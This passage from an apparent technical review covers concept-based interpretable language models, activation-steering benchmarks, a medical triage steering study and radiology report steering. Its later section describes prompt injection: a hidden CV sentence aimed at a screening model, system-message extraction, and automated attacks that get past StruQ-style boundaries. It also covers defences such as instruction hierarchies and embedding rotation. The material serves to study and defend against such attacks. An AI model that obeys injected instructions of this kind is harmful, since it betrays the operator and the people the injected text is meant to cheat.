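These measures worked unevenly. The independence loss, which is higher when named and discovered concepts overlap more, fell from 1.91 after pretraining to 1.55 after mid-training, then rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned model, the version that answers users' requests, therefore has the most overlap.

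### What counts as going through a concept

Guide Labs' best-known figure is that over 84% of the contribution to Steerling's predictions comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction tuning. They calculate it as

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|} .$$

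The numerator of the module's share includes the discovered concepts, whose meanings nobody chose. In the landlord example, the named concepts add up to −0.3 for "dog", the discovered one contributes 1.0 and the residual contributes 0.3. The module's share is 1.3 / 1.6 = 81%, but the named concepts' share is 19%. The absolute values can also mislead. If the named part contributes 5, the discovered part −5 and the residual 1, the module's share is 91%, even though its two parts cancel and the score equals the residual.

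One of the company's own tests suggests that the figure depends heavily on the discovered directions, which are unnamed. To save memory, Steerling confines these 101,196 directions to a 256-dimensional subspace of its 4,096 dimensions. In small models without this restriction, the module's share was about 90% instead of 80%, but the named concepts matched their names no better.

Guide Labs removed the residual pathway from the trained Steerling and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the pathway from the start and saw a large, lasting loss of capability. On HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, that model levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the residual. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's margin over chance was almost halved. The two findings are compatible, because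 a network may need the residual to learn well but later manage without it on some multiple-choice questions. Madsen and colleagues kept the pathway, so Steerling retains a channel that no concept describes.

### The price of the module

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: GPT-style decoders and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each family they set four compute budgets, trained several sizes of model at each, and fitted the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ to a power of the compute $C$:

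$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}.$$

| Family | $\alpha$ without concepts | $\alpha$ with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

In the GPT-style family, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 13% without concepts and by 15% with them. Madsen and colleagues describe the effect of adding concepts as a small, fixed offset and conclude that the performance penalty of interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

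Taken literally, the fits imply that models with concepts improve faster. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, which carry the full list of concepts and are unusually weak for their compute. The concept module holds 89% of the parameters in a model whose other layers have about 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling. Its size grows with the width of the network, while the rest grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. The company projects that the module's share would fall below 1% in the largest models.

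The study supports the conclusion over a narrower range than the company's summary suggests. Madsen and colleagues refer to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the range is that wide only if it includes Steerling, a single diffusion model. Without Steerling, the compute budgets span a factor of 31 for models with concepts and 17 for models without them. The largest budget for a GPT-style decoder with concepts was about 1/250 of Steerling's. Steerling's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small diffusion models. Nobody can say how much of that loss is due to the concepts without an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model that lacks the concept module.

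Four measures of interpretability improved with compute in both families. One of them, concept loss, is weak evidence on its own that the module detects concepts. Steerling's concept loss is 0.002, but with about eight labels per chunk, giving all 33,732 concepts the same low probability would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs has better evidence. It reports an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that if one passage contains a concept and another doesn't, the first gets the higher score about 96 times in 100.

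The table compares average benchmark scores, in per cent, for Steerling and other open models.

| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues put the base version within about 10% of its peers' average, which is roughly right, but the gap grows to 26% after instruction tuning. None of these peers is newer than early 2025.

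The peer models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gap between them and Steerling doesn't measure how much using concepts lowers performance. Steerling's performance also suffered for reasons unrelated to concepts. Its pretraining schedule hid too many tokens late in the run, and its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training raised the score to 46.4%, still below the 65.9% scored by LLaDA, another diffusion model.

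### Teaching the model to respond

Steerling's designers expected a model built around concepts to be steerable through them. To push the text towards a concept, a program adds the concept's direction to the activations at masked positions, from a chosen layer upwards. In a company post, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that this is more dependable than prompting because the network itself uses the direction.

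The results for the pretrained model didn't support this. Madsen and colleagues tried 72 random concepts. A language model rated how clearly each concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
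| Concept's name and description in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding the direction, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Adding the direction brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it damaged the writing so much that the prompt was better overall. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues link this failure to rare concepts and attribute it to training, during which the network had never encountered an added direction.

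Mid-training therefore included four short phases of practice. The program added a concept's direction and rewarded the module for detecting it. A second reward favoured words that are unusually common in passages about the concept. In a controlled comparison, the practice raised the concept rating from 1.21 to 1.24 and quality from 0.99 to 1.14. Most of the gain in the concept rating came from the rest of mid-training.

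The comparison with prompting covers only the pretrained model. Nguyen's larger test, which used 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, had no prompting baseline. In that test, steering raised the concept rating from 0.02 to 0.78, while quality fell from 1.63 to 1.37.

### Directions computed from a number

Steerling has a single bottleneck, which gives no information about the layers below it, and a wide learned codebook at every layer is slow because the processor must keep fetching entries from memory. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, avoid the fetching by computing each direction from its index number. They assume that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because the network can learn to give them meanings.

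The rule uses parity, that is, whether a count is even or odd. In a toy version with four dimensions and three-bit index numbers, each dimension checks a fixed selection of bits: the first and second, the first and third, the second and third, or all three. An even number of ones gives a plus sign and an odd number a minus sign. Feature 5 is 101 in binary and feature 6 is 110, so their directions are

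$$\phi_5 = \tfrac12(-1, +1, -1, +1), \qquad \phi_6 = \tfrac12(+1, -1, -1, +1).$$

Their inner product is ¼(−1 − 1 + 1 + 1) = 0, so they are exactly perpendicular. In the real models, the inner product of any two features is at most about 0.06 with 1,024 dimensions and about 0.04 with 2,048.

The bottleneck comes before the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each position separately. A search scores an initial set of features, then only the "children" of the best ones. The feed-forward part receives only the sum of the features the search keeps, so these layers have no equivalent of Steerling's residual pathway at that point.

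Computing the directions instead of learning them saves a lot of training time. In a GPT-2-style model with 205 million parameters, parity bottlenecks slowed training by a factor of 1.5, while learned ones slowed it by a factor of 4.6 and increased the model's size to a billion parameters. But models with parity bottlenecks learn less from each token. To match an ordinary transformer's loss, the small model needed 9.4 times as many tokens, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times as many. Mack and colleagues estimate that training the larger model takes 8 to 14 times the resources needed for an ordinary model with similar capability.

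In return, steering worked somewhat better. The highest concept score from a language-model judge was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary transformer, and fluency declined more slowly as steering grew stronger. Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard the parts of an added vector that match no active feature. In three small tasks, such as choosing a pronoun of the right gender, changing the model's answer took fewer edits than with SAE features.

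The features have no names until someone studies them, and they are harder to describe than SAE features. On an automated test of how well descriptions fit features, these features scored 0.80, while two kinds of SAE trained on the ordinary model scored 0.86 and 0.89. Positive and negative values of one feature usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues treated each sign as a separate feature.

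Attention still uses the ordinary activations. Mack and colleagues left out bottlenecks before attention because they made the features less interpretable in early experiments. A word can therefore influence later words through attention without any feature recording it.

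## How well changing a code changes the text

A full test of steering measures whether the target appears, whether the text stays fluent and on task, what else changes, and how a random change of the same size compares. For example, if a user asks for a soup recipe while the code for tenancy law is switched on, a mention of a landlord may be an effect of the code. The test should also check whether the answer is still a readable recipe, whether its quantities and cooking times are as good as before, and whether a random change would have brought in a landlord just as often. Most tests of topic steering cover only the target and the quality of the text.

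### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing ways to steer a model, and Castillo and colleagues still used its scoring in late 2026. It covers two layers each of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers expressing each concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Wu and colleagues then tested whether each steering method could make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated everyday instructions.

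A language-model judge gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for how well the answer relates to the instruction ($i$), and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}, \qquad \text{or 0 if any of the three is 0.}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore can't make up for ruined text by mentioning the concept constantly.

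Steering also requires choosing a strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that did best on five instructions, and reported its scores on five others. They also measured how well most of the methods *detect* a concept in a passage, using AUROC (another name for AUC), where guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
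| Prompt | 0.894 | 92.9 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 93.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 94.2 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.165 | 69.5 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 91.7 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 94.0 |

For the prompt, a language model wrote a request to include the concept, and the program put that request before the user's instruction. LoReFT and LoRA train a small number of extra weights for each concept. The methods below them add a single vector to the activations. The difference in means is the average activation in answers with the concept minus the average in answers without it. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose weights serve as the vector. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector jointly for detection and steering.

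Prompting and fine-tuning beat every vector on average. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at the earlier layer of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 against 0.698. In the 9B model, prompting improved to about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 fell further behind. Strengthening any vector steadily lowered the instruction score.

A direction can detect a concept very well without being a good way to make the model write about it. The detection and steering scores in the table hardly agree. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but the worst listed at steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept raised detection from 69.5% to 91.7% but made steering slightly worse.

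Scores from other tests are hard to compare with AxBench's, even when they use the same scale. Nguyen reports a harmonic mean of 0.997 for Steerling, the model built around named concepts. This is higher than the score for prompting in AxBench, but Nguyen's test used a different judge and two ratings instead of three. Nguyen's figure also equals the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, whereas AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. If one answer scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, AxBench's method gives 0 and Nguyen's gives 1.

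AxBench also omits two of the measurements. Its instruction score measures relevance, so a recipe with the wrong cooking time could still get full marks. Its main comparison also doesn't include a random vector, though this matters less for topics. Steerling's unsteered text almost never expressed the requested concepts, so a random change would rarely produce the right one by chance.

### Better labels for SAE features

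Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the low SAE scores were partly due to poor labels, since the published descriptions often name a particular word when the feature represents something broader. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* with a new way of choosing and labelling features for Gemma 2 9B.

They replaced the descriptions with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. An SAE feature "predicts" a tag for a post if it is active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. A program scores these predictions against the real tags, heavily penalising features that are active on unrelated posts. It drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that do badly on a separate measure of how strongly they affect the output, then keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

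With these features, steering on several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result and far above the original SAE score. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on a layer and four forums they had held out. They also tried keeping the old labels and changing only the choice of features. The features their procedure picked still beat random ones, so better-worded labels don't explain the whole gain.

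According to the subtitle, SAEs outperform "simple baselines", but SAE steering still scored below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the new SAE scores come from well-matched and fairly popular topics. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original concepts, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen list tuning the steering strength separately for each feature as another difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already tuned it for each concept. The procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

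SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap comes from damage to the rest of the answer. With the "China" feature turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, added a warning about excessive drinking, and scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for production.

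Their examples also show how much the scores depend on the judge. When asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model with the "dinosaur" feature suggested names for a "dinosaur-themed" channel, and the judge gave it the top score for following the instruction. With the "ornithology" feature, the model wrote a biography of Walt Disney as a small bird who grew up among finches, and the judge rated the concept as completely absent.

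### A test on missed emergencies

Steering a dinosaur feature succeeds if the model writes about dinosaurs, but a hospital that wants to correct a model's mistakes needs steering to change wrong answers and leave right ones alone. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether steering could do this in medical triage, which means deciding which patients need urgent attention.

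The test used 400 short cases. A doctor wrote 200 of them, including 132 with a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction or an overdose. The other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 contained a hazard. Three doctors decided which cases were hazardous. The models had to assess each message and recommend an action in free text. Steerling caught 51 of the 144 hazards, or 35%. Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model, caught 65, or 45%.

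For Steerling, a program found the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most between caught and missed hazards, leaving out the case under test, and set them to chosen values. The remaining methods were for Qwen:

- **SAE features.** Basu and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at their average strength in caught hazards, or at twice that.
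- **Activation patching.** They projected each layer's activations onto the vocabulary to see where words like "emergency" became more likely. These words never came near the top of the list, but caught and missed hazards differed most at layer 22. There they added the average activation for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to a standard length.
- **Probing and a "truthfulness separator vector".** They trained linear probes at every layer to recognise hazards, then added a vector at layer 23, where the best probe was.

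The separator vector follows the same formula as the patching vector, so the two are nearly the same method tried at neighbouring layers. The table gives the main results. The Steerling rows cover only the hazards that the doctor wrote.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set high within their normal range | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
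| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard-related SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
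| Qwen, random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Setting hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than setting random ones (p = 0.84, so chance could easily produce the difference). The best of the five fixed settings was zero, which is also odd. If these concepts had carried a warning that was not affecting the model's output, turning them up should have helped more than turning them off.

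The separator vector did best, although it left 76% of the missed hazards unfixed. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10. At strength 5, the separator vector fixed ten more cases than it broke, while a random vector broke six more than it fixed, so the vector's direction probably mattered.

The best linear probe on Qwen's activations reached an AUROC of 98.2%, so it nearly always rated a hazard above a harmless case. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the hazards nearly perfectly but fails to act on that information, and that current methods can't reliably close the gap. AxBench shows a similar mismatch between detection and steering, but here the failures can affect patients.

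### How far the triage result reaches

The study's weakest point is its scoring. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911", "ambulance" or "call your doctor" and counted a detection if it found one. It would count "There is no need for an ambulance" but miss "Contact the patient's healthcare provider", even though the prompt made such wording likely by saying that a care coordinator had shared the message. Another 21 of the doctor's hazards concern privacy, and a good answer to those might contain none of the phrases.

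When Basu and colleagues refined the scoring program, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105 of the 144 hazards (73%). For at least 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards, then, the answer had already recommended action in different words. They argue that the crude scoring applies equally with and without steering and so doesn't bias the comparison. But in some of the 19 fixes, the vector may only have changed the wording of an adequate answer.

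Steerling had a more basic problem, which was that it barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, probably because it was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The study used version 0.1.2, and the package page for that version, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, describes a base model with an instruction-tuned one still to come. The company's Clarity platform runs on an instruction-tuned Steerling, but *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced it in June, after the triage study.

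If a model's answers are close to random, any disturbance will appear to fix some and break others. After random concepts were set to zero, Steerling flagged 44 of the doctor's 132 hazards, or a third. If it had drawn new answers at that rate regardless of its earlier ones, it would on average have flagged 28 of the 85 hazards it had previously missed and missed 31 of the 47 it had previously detected. The actual figures were 26 and 29. The study's conditions don't include a second unsteered run with a different random seed, which would have shown how much of the effect is just this reshuffling.

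Basu and colleagues mistakenly describe Steerling's 33,732 concepts as medical. Guide Labs, which built the list by tagging general training text, describes them as patterns that a person would recognise and does not restrict them to medicine. The mistake affects how much to expect from the test. A hospital using the model as intended would presumably search for a concept by name, such as drug interactions. The study instead picked concepts by statistics from tens of thousands of candidates, often with only a handful of cases in a category. The chosen concepts had an average strength of 0.053 for caught hazards and 0.051 for missed ones, so there was almost no difference to exploit. Setting a concept to 1 was too large a change, because the highest strength observed anywhere in the data was 0.63.

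The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues had no ready-made SAE for Qwen, so they trained one on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, compared with about ten in the sparsest SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used. Such a dense code hardly separates one property from another. The complete lack of effect is also strange, because replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's imperfect copy should change at least a few answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a bug in the software that applies the edit would also produce no effect.

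Even the 98.2% AUROC probably overstates how well the probes detect hazards, because the doctor wrote 92% of the hazards but only 27% of the harmless cases. A probe that only distinguished the doctor's writing from real patients' messages would reach about 83%. The probe on the earliest layer, where the network has done little processing, already reached 96.4%, so much of what the probes detected could be wording. Basu and colleagues also subtract Qwen's 45% from the probe's 98% to get a "53-point gap", but the 98% measures how often the probe ranks a hazard above a harmless case, while the 45% is the share of hazards Qwen caught.

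Despite these flaws, the study's failures are a fair warning that a readable concept or an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a working control. The study is weak evidence that steering can't correct errors, especially for Steerling, whose base model could barely do the task and so left little to correct.

### Topics and judgements

Steering towards a topic asks for the same change in every text. Correcting a judgement asks for a change that depends on the case. To see why this is harder, let $s(x)$ be a model's score for case $x$, with a positive score meaning that it recommends urgent care. If a steering vector has the same effect on every case, the new score is

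$$s'(x) = s(x) + b .$$

With $b = 1$, a missed hazard at −0.5 moves to 0.5 and becomes a detection, but a harmless case at −0.5 also moves to 0.5 and becomes a false alarm. The order of the cases hasn't changed, so the model is no better at telling hazards from harmless cases and only flags more of both. That can be worthwhile if it was missing too many hazards, but a hospital could get a similar effect by instructing it to be careful. Real networks aren't this simple, and a vector can affect some cases more than others. Still, a test of correction has to count false alarms, and the triage study's comparison of methods counts only the hazards. The vector that fixed 19 and broke 4 might have sent many healthy patients to hospital. Basu and colleagues also computed the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

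There is much better evidence that steering can change a text's topic than that it can correct errors. In AxBench, in Jørgensen and Hansen's tests and in Steerling, strengthening a concept often made the model write about it, but this lowered the text's quality somewhat, and prompting usually worked better overall. None of these tests measured whether steering corrected wrong answers.

The best evidence for correction comes from radiology. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered three models that write chest X-ray reports. These models sometimes report a finding that isn't in the image, miss one that is, or get a finding's location or severity wrong. The researchers trained SAEs on each model's activations and looked for features that affect such errors.

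They chose the features differently from Basu and colleagues. They first compared reports with many errors to reports with few, which gave about 500 candidates per layer. The program then switched off one candidate at a time, had the model rewrite 100 validation reports, and counted the errors again. If errors fell, the feature went on a list to suppress, and if they rose, it went on a list to boost. A feature that merely accompanies errors would go on neither list, because switching it off would not change the error count.

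During writing, the program edits four layers at once, setting harmful features to zero and doubling helpful ones. It adds only the difference that the edit makes to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big[D(f') - D(f)\big],$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit, $D$ is the SAE's decoder and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. The SAE's copying errors appear in both terms and largely cancel. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues blended the SAE's copy into the activations instead, the reports got sharply worse once the copy made up a quarter or more of the mix.

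On 3,314 test images, a composite of four measures of report quality rose by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% for the three models. The component scores reported for the third model imply a starting composite of 26.6, not the 25.0 in the paper, which would make its gain about 10%. GREEN, a measure of clinical accuracy, improved significantly for all three. The same edits raised GREEN by 7.7% on X-rays from another collection, with no further tuning. Helpful features were similar across the models, but harmful ones were specific to each, so a list of features to suppress in one model can't simply be reused in another.

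The gains are modest, and GREEN, a score produced by a language model, was used both to choose the features and to judge the result. Part of the improvement may also be in style. In the second model, the text became 5.1 points more similar to the human-written reports, while a separate score for naming the right findings fell from 53.3 to 52.6.

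## A control channel that text cannot overwrite

In most steering tests so far, nobody was trying to undo the steering. A deployed model, however, reads text from people its operator doesn't control, such as users, email senders and web page owners. This text shares a channel with the operator's prompt, so anyone who can add text can also add instructions, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in their CV that tells the screening model to give them the top score.

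In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare this weakness to one in early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, and people used it to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

### How three sentences change a belief

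Text can also redirect a model without containing any command. As with the hidden coin, a decoder without a source label has to infer the source from the text so far. Castillo and colleagues use the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. Suppose it is 95% sure that it is writing encyclopedia text, which means odds of 19 to 1. Someone then adds three sentences, each five times as likely on a forum as in an encyclopedia. If the sentences are independent evidence, each one divides the odds by five:

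$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^{3} = \frac{19}{125} = 0.152, \qquad p = \frac{0.152}{1.152} \approx 0.13 .$$

Whoever writes the context controls the model's belief. Here that belief falls from 95% to 79%, then 43%, then 13%, and the model's next sentence will probably read like a forum post.

A model that receives the source as a fixed input doesn't need to infer it from the text. If the input is "encyclopedia", it stays "encyclopedia" however many forum sentences the context contains. In practice, the model may still imitate those sentences, especially if its training never paired an encyclopedia label with forum text.

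Trained models do shift their beliefs in roughly this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, say, a narcissist would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. The results closely fit

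$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m ,$$

where $b$ is the model's initial belief in the personality, $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of a steering vector, and the other letters are fitted constants. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

The exponent makes each further example count for less than the one before, so the three-sentence calculation overstates how fast the belief changes. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences, the belief would take nine forum sentences to fall to 13%. The formula also shows that enough contrary text can outweigh activation steering, because a steering vector adds a constant to the log-odds while further text keeps adding evidence.

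### Marking which text to obey

The most common training defence keeps everything in one stream and teaches the model to rank its parts. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message above the user's messages, and those above text from tools such as web search. Some training examples split a harmless request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across several levels and train the model to fulfil all of it. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved defence against system message extraction by 63%, but the model sometimes refused harmless requests.

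Such training has improved. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to raise GPT-5 Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

StruQ, a system by Chen and colleagues, separates instructions from data with reserved tokens. A program removes these tokens from the data so that nobody can forge the boundary, and fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. The strongest automated attack on Llama still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%, by getting the model to follow instructions in the data without forging the boundary.

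*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) marks every data token instead of only the boundary. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The word "delete" therefore has one vector in an instruction and another in an email that the model is summarising. One test measured whether models follow instructions in the instruction part while ignoring those in the data. After fine-tuning on ordinary examples, models with the rotation scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than standard models with the same fine-tuning.

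The rotation also lowered the average success rate of injections, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, the model followed it almost twice as often, which indicates that the rotation had an effect. The method requires a system that identifies in advance which text is data, and Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges.

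These methods make it easier for a decoder to distinguish instructions from data. But both still pass through the same layers and mix in the same attention steps, so keeping them separate depends on what the model learned in training.

### Mancelle's separate input

Castillo and colleagues give the decoder a second input that carries a set of concepts instead of running text. Their Mancelle models receive this input from the start of pretraining. The larger model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters.

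The concepts come from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 65,536 features. Castillo and colleagues reduced them in three steps:

1. **Filtering.** They dropped features that were active too rarely or in more than half of all passages. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rejected features without a clear, consistent meaning, which left 16,261. In a sample of 150 features, the researchers agreed with about 80% of its judgements.
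2. **Grouping.** A clustering program combined features with similar descriptions into 1,714 groups. An average passage still activated 423 groups, most of them generic.
3. **Selection.** A program chose the groups that best covered the training text while limiting how many could be active in a passage to about 100. The result is 844 units, which together represent 7,208 features.

To prepare the training data, a program cuts each document into segments of about 256 tokens. It runs each segment through Gemma separately, so the signal describes only that segment. A unit is active if any of its features is active anywhere in the segment.

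The signal lists some of the most active units as positive and some inactive units as negative, typically about a dozen of each, and omits the rest. For a segment about a dispute over a rented flat, the positive units might include tenancy and courts, and the negative units might include cooking. The number of each varies at random so that the model doesn't learn to rely on a fixed number.

An encoder with as many layers as the decoder turns the units into vectors. Every decoder layer reads them through cross-attention:

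$$h' = h + \operatorname{CrossAttn}\big(h,\; E(f_j)\big),$$

where $h$ holds the activations of the text in segment $j$, $f_j$ is the segment's signal and $E$ is the encoder. No connection leads from the decoder back to the encoder, so the text can't change $E(f_j)$.

The text can still change how the decoder uses the signal, because the text determines the queries and most of the other activations. So although the architecture prevents text from overwriting the signal, training must still make the decoder depend on it.

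### Making the text less reliable

Castillo and colleagues made the text less predictable so that the earlier text would not make the signal redundant. They cut the documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. A passage about volcanoes might then lead into one about income tax, and only the signal gives the decoder information about the change. At these joins, the negative units are those that the original continuation would have activated much more strongly, so the signal in this example would point toward tax and away from volcanoes.

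In a test with the smaller Mancelle-400M, this splicing made steering about 12% stronger at the highest setting without affecting fluency. Resistance to adversarial text was similar with and without splicing, so there is no clear evidence that it makes the control more robust.

Since there is no finished segment to label during generation, Mancelle also learns to predict which units will be active in the next segment. The training loss is

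$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} ,$$

where the first term is for predicting tokens and the second for predicting units. After each segment, a program uses the highest-scoring units as the next positive signals and the lowest-scoring ones as the next negative signals. These predictions come from the text so far and add no information to it. They let the model write by itself, and a person who wants to steer it can replace them.

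After pretraining, the model was fine-tuned on conversations, including 361,018 steered ones. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the steered answers by responding to ordinary questions in a way that expressed a randomly chosen concept without naming it. A check removed 12% of these answers because the question had one correct answer and the steered answer contradicted the unsteered one.

### Steering from examples or a sentence

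Castillo and colleagues steer Mancelle in two ways. One uses 144 short texts, half of which express the desired concept. A program calculates how much more active each unit is in that half than in the other, and blends the resulting target with the model's own predictions. At the highest strength, the target replaces the predictions completely.

The other way needs only a one-sentence description, which a program compares with the description of every unit, favouring the closest matches. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 to the targets fitted from examples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A small network, trained on other concepts to correct the matches, raised the similarity to 0.41.

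Actual steering improved much less. On AxBench's 0-to-2 scale, the concept score rose from 1.10 to 1.14 and fluency from 0.83 to 0.93. Very different combinations of units can apparently lead the model to the same topic, so a poor match to the fitted target doesn't necessarily mean poor steering.

With examples, Mancelle-3B had a concept score of 1.31 and a fluency score of 0.97. The next table gives the same two scores for three ordinary models: Pythia 2.8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. Pythia is an older research model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned for conversation. Each method's scores are from the strength that gave its highest concept score. Without steering, all the models have concept scores just under 0.3.

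| Method (concept / fluency) | Pythia | Qwen2.5 | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.45 / 1.22 | 1.19 / 1.57 | 1.21 / 1.45 |
| LoRA, trained for each concept | 0.89 / 1.17 | 1.03 / 1.57 | 0.95 / 1.49 |
| Difference in means | 1.11 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.25 |
| Linear probe | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 1.24 | 0.51 / 0.56 |
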